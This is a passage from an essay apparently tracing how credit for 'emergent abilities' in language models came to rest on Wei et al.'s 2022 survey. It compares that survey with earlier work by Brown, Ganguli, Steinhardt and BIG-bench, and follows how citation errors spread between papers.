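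| Absent in small models, present in large ones | Wei and colleagues, as their definition; implied in Hendrycks and colleagues' arithmetic example | Three-digit addition in GPT-3 |
| Sudden and unpredictable | Hendrycks and colleagues, as "unexpected jumps"; Wei and colleagues, as a feature of emergent abilities; Steinhardt calls the sudden cases phase transitions | A score that stays at chance and then shoots up |

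Anderson and Kaplan et al. described the second idea but did not call it emergence. Hopfield used the word to mean a property of the whole that the parts lack, which is not one of the meanings in the table.

Wei and colleagues started from the second sense and narrowed it to the third. Steinhardt's definition applied to changes in almost any quantity, including temperature, storage or length of training, while theirs applied only to changes in the scale of a language model. They also replaced "qualitative change", which is a matter of judgment, with a comparison of small and large models' test scores. Their definition excludes grokking, because it happens within a single model of fixed size.

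In another respect, Wei and colleagues made the idea less precise by describing emergent abilities as phase transitions. Steinhardt had kept the two apart, at least in his definitions. This left their version more exposed to Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 criticism. If GPT-3's arithmetic does improve smoothly, one digit at a time, there is no phase transition. But a model that has gone from useless to reliable at addition has arguably still changed qualitatively, which is all that Steinhardt's definition requires.

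Rishi Bommasani, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang co-wrote both the Stanford report and the 2022 survey. In October 2021, Steinhardt told them and their colleagues that their definition of emergence described something else. The survey, which came out the following June, used an adapted version of his definition.

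## How did the credit come to rest on one paper?

Before June 2022, other researchers had measured sudden jumps in performance, called them emergence and disagreed about what the word meant. Some later writers cite only Wei and colleagues, and may mean that the group discovered the phenomenon, introduced the idea or popularized the term. The group did not discover the phenomenon, since the GPT-3 paper had reported a jump in arithmetic two years earlier. There is good evidence that it popularized the term. Whether it introduced the idea depends on how the idea is defined.

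Outright claims that Wei et al. discovered emergent abilities seem to be rare. Four searches of arXiv, the online archive where most AI papers first appear, found no paper stating that Wei et al. "first identified" these abilities or "coined" the term. The searches did not cover encyclopedias or the press, and nobody has measured how common the belief is. Most of the evidence for the belief consists of imprecise verbs and citations of Wei et al. alone, which could easily mislead a reader.

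*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) comes closest to crediting Wei et al. with a discovery. It says they "identified numerous tasks exhibiting emergent behavior", such as multi-digit arithmetic, word unscrambling and answering questions in Persian. That is fair for the unscrambling and Persian tasks if "identified" means "picked out", since Wei et al. took them from BIG-bench and classed them as emergent. But if it means "discovered", the claim is wrong about arithmetic, where Brown et al. had already pointed out the jump.

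*Agentic Large Language Models* cites Wei et al. alone for capabilities that "appear suddenly" with scale. Such a citation could be for a discovery, a definition or a convenient summary, and readers can't tell which.

### "Introduced the idea"

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who study complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, credit the 2022 paper most strongly. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, they write that it "introduced the idea" that language models show "sudden, unexpected 'emergent' capacities" as networks and training data grow.

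Taken literally, the claim that Wei et al. first identified emergent abilities is wrong. In February 2022, four months before their survey, Ganguli and colleagues wrote that specific capabilities can appear "abruptly and discontinuously". They warned that harmful ones "may emerge at scale (that will not exist in smaller models)" and might be hard to anticipate. Together, these statements cover the whole idea as Krakauer and his coauthors describe it.

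More charitably, they may have meant the label or the definition. They put "emergent" in quotation marks, and their introduction presents Wei et al. as one example from a wider literature. They would be right about the definition but still wrong about the label, because Hendrycks's group and Steinhardt had both already used it for abilities that appear with scale. But few readers would take "introduced the idea" to mean "wrote the definition".

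Readers would not correct that impression by checking their reference list, which leaves out the GPT-3 paper, BIG-bench, Ganguli et al. and Steinhardt. They do cite Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper for the scaling laws that the jumps seemed to break. In that paper, Kaplan and colleagues had also suggested that smooth improvement might hide qualitative changes.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that AI researchers use "emergence" too loosely, and that a jump in test scores is not enough to show it. They would reserve the word for cases where a network has also formed a simpler internal description of its task, one that explains its behavior without reference to individual parameters. They were not writing a history, and their argument does not depend on who first reported the jumps.

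In *Emergence*, a long review of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) credits Wei et al. with precision rather than discovery. McKenzie, a physicist, likens the arrival of ChatGPT to a phase transition and writes that Wei et al. had made this perspective "concrete and rigorous". McKenzie also notes that their graphs summarize results from a range of research groups. "Rigorous" seems generous, since McKenzie observes a few pages later that researchers are struggling to agree on metrics that show clear discontinuities.

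McKenzie also quotes the survey's general definition of emergence and correctly notes that the survey cited Anderson's "More Is Different". But Wei et al. adapted the definition from Steinhardt, whom McKenzie doesn't mention in the section on language models. This omission makes the definition seem to pass straight from Anderson's 1972 physics essay to the 2022 survey, with nobody in AI taking it up in between.

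Quanta Magazine's 2024 article begins with BIG-bench and its "breakthrough" behavior, and adds that other studies had found similar leaps. It then turns to a paper published in August 2022 that called the abilities "emergent". The paper did use that word, but the article mentions no earlier use, which makes the term appear to originate there. The article also credits the jump in three-digit addition to BIG-bench, although OpenAI had published such a jump two years before BIG-bench.

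### How one result changed hands

Three-digit addition is a good test case because the same figures appear in one text after another. Brown and colleagues measured them in the GPT-3 paper, and Ganguli and colleagues repeated them, citing that paper. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci took them from Ganguli's group for their 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey*, and Krakauer and colleagues took them from the survey.

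| Text | Accuracy on three-digit addition | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues (2020) | Under 10% at 13 billion parameters, 80.2% at 175 billion | Their own tests of GPT-3 |
| Ganguli and colleagues (2022) | Under 1% for any model below 6 billion, 8% at 13 billion, 80% at 175 billion | The GPT-3 paper |
| Berti and colleagues (2025) | 1% at 6 billion, 8% at 13 billion, 80% at 175 billion | Ganguli and colleagues |
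| Krakauer and colleagues (2025) | 1% at 6 billion, 8% at 13 billion, 80% at 175 billion | Berti and colleagues |

Ganguli et al. described every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters, but Berti et al. misreported this as a single model with 6 billion. GPT-3 had no version of that size; the nearest had 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The error is harmless, but Krakauer et al. repeat it, which is consistent with their statement that they relied on the survey by Berti et al.

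Berti et al. also leave out the name GPT-3 when they give the figures, although it appears in a summary table elsewhere in their survey. Krakauer et al. never name the model. They cite Berti et al., but they give the figures in the middle of a paragraph about Wei et al., between a description of the graphs in the 2022 paper and a quotation from it. A reader would naturally assume that Wei's group had run the test.

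The figures Krakauer et al. give don't fit the 2022 paper very well. That paper's main table lists three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters, but they call the result at that size only a slight improvement and place the sudden jump at 175 billion.

Berti et al. made another mistake that affects the credit more directly. They write that Wei et al.'s definition is the most used in the academic literature and cite three papers as evidence. One of the three, by Ganguli's group, came out four months before the definition and could not have used it. Wei et al. cited Ganguli et al., but a reader who trusted Berti et al.'s citation would think the influence went the other way.

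The same survey also omits Steinhardt from its history of definitions, which goes from Lewes to Anderson to Hopfield and then, forty years later, to Wei et al. Berti et al. cite Steinhardt's post elsewhere, but for a sudden rise in translation scores. They seem not to have noticed that the post was also the source of Wei et al.'s general definition.

### More careful accounts

Berti and colleagues are more careful about the definition itself. They call Wei et al.'s definition the first specific to large language models, which is a much narrower claim than crediting Wei et al. with the idea. The claim is reasonably accurate, since Steinhardt's definition was broader and Ganguli's group used a different name. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats it almost word for word, so accurate statements are being copied as well as mistakes.

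In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík lists the names that researchers have given to abrupt improvements, including "breakthroughs", "breaks", "phase change" and "discontinuous dynamics". He assigns "emergence" to Wei et al. and "breakthroughs" to both BIG-bench and Ganguli et al. The list shows that several groups were describing much the same thing, but it divides the terms too neatly, since Havlík has just quoted Ganguli et al. saying that performance on a task can "emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale".

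Havlík thinks "emergence" stands out from rival terms because people have tried to define it for language models. But he objects that Wei et al.'s definition describes the shape of a graph and ignores what happens inside the network.

*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) shares the credit in a single sentence, which cites Ganguli et al., BIG-bench and Wei et al. together for the phenomenon and the GPT-3 paper for the models in which researchers often observe it.

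CSET's explainer gives the best short history. It names Steinhardt as the source Wei et al. referred to and says that Anderson's essay had inspired him. A footnote lists earlier texts that used "emergence" for unexpected jumps (Bommasani et al., Steinhardt in 2021, Hendrycks et al., Steinhardt in 2022, and Ganguli et al.) and ends with "and finally Wei et al. (2022)".

The same explainer supports the claim that Wei et al. popularized the term. According to the explainer, their paper is the most cited one about the phenomenon, and the concept began to get much more attention after it appeared. The paper had more than 5,500 citations by July 2026, according to McKenzie, but a citation count doesn't show what people think a paper discovered.

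### Why this paper?

Nobody appears to have studied why Wei et al. got the credit, so any explanation is an inference. The paper's title may be one reason. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* names the phenomenon, so anyone who searches for the term will find the paper. The GPT-3 paper is called *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and the main post in which Steinhardt defined emergence is called *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. A newcomer would not guess from either title that the work had anything to do with emergent abilities.

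The definition probably mattered more. It fits in one sentence, which CSET, McKenzie, Havlík, Berti et al., and the "limit theory" and "layerwise linear models" papers all quote word for word. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a longer version from the same paper and praise it as crisp. A writer who needs to explain the term can copy the definition and add a citation. The citation is correct, but it can also look like credit for identifying the phenomenon.

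The paper was also a convenient catalogue, since its main table drew on 16 earlier papers and few writers will cite all 16 when they can cite one. This is normal academic practice and usually harmless, but it obscures who did the original work. Berti et al. and McKenzie even place Wei's list of 137 abilities in the paper's appendix, although Wei published it separately.

Timing may have helped. The preprint came out in June 2022, and ChatGPT followed that November, bringing a large new audience that wanted to know why language models had suddenly become so capable. The survey was recent and had an answer of sorts. But BIG-bench also came out in June, had more than 400 authors, and included a formula for measuring the jumps and its own name for them, "breakthroughness", which did not catch on. So timing can't be the whole explanation, and the comparison gives some support to the idea that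 the survey's title and simple definition explain why it got the credit.

Finally, critics gave Wei et al. the most prominence when they attacked the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues got the history right, citing the GPT-3 paper, Ganguli et al., BIG-bench and Wei et al. for the claims about arithmetic. But they took their definition from Wei et al., and their opening figure reproduces that paper's graphs, so someone who looked only at the first two pages would associate the claim with that paper alone.

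Later accounts often reduce the debate to those two papers. Havlík, for instance, contrasts Schaeffer's "mirage hypothesis" with a "scale hypothesis" that he attributes to Wei et al. The simplification reached the US Congress, where, according to CSET, the House Science Committee wrote that the 2022 paper had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". If Schaeffer's group were right, their argument would apply equally to the arithmetic curve that OpenAI published in 2020, but the committee's remark was about the 2022 paper.
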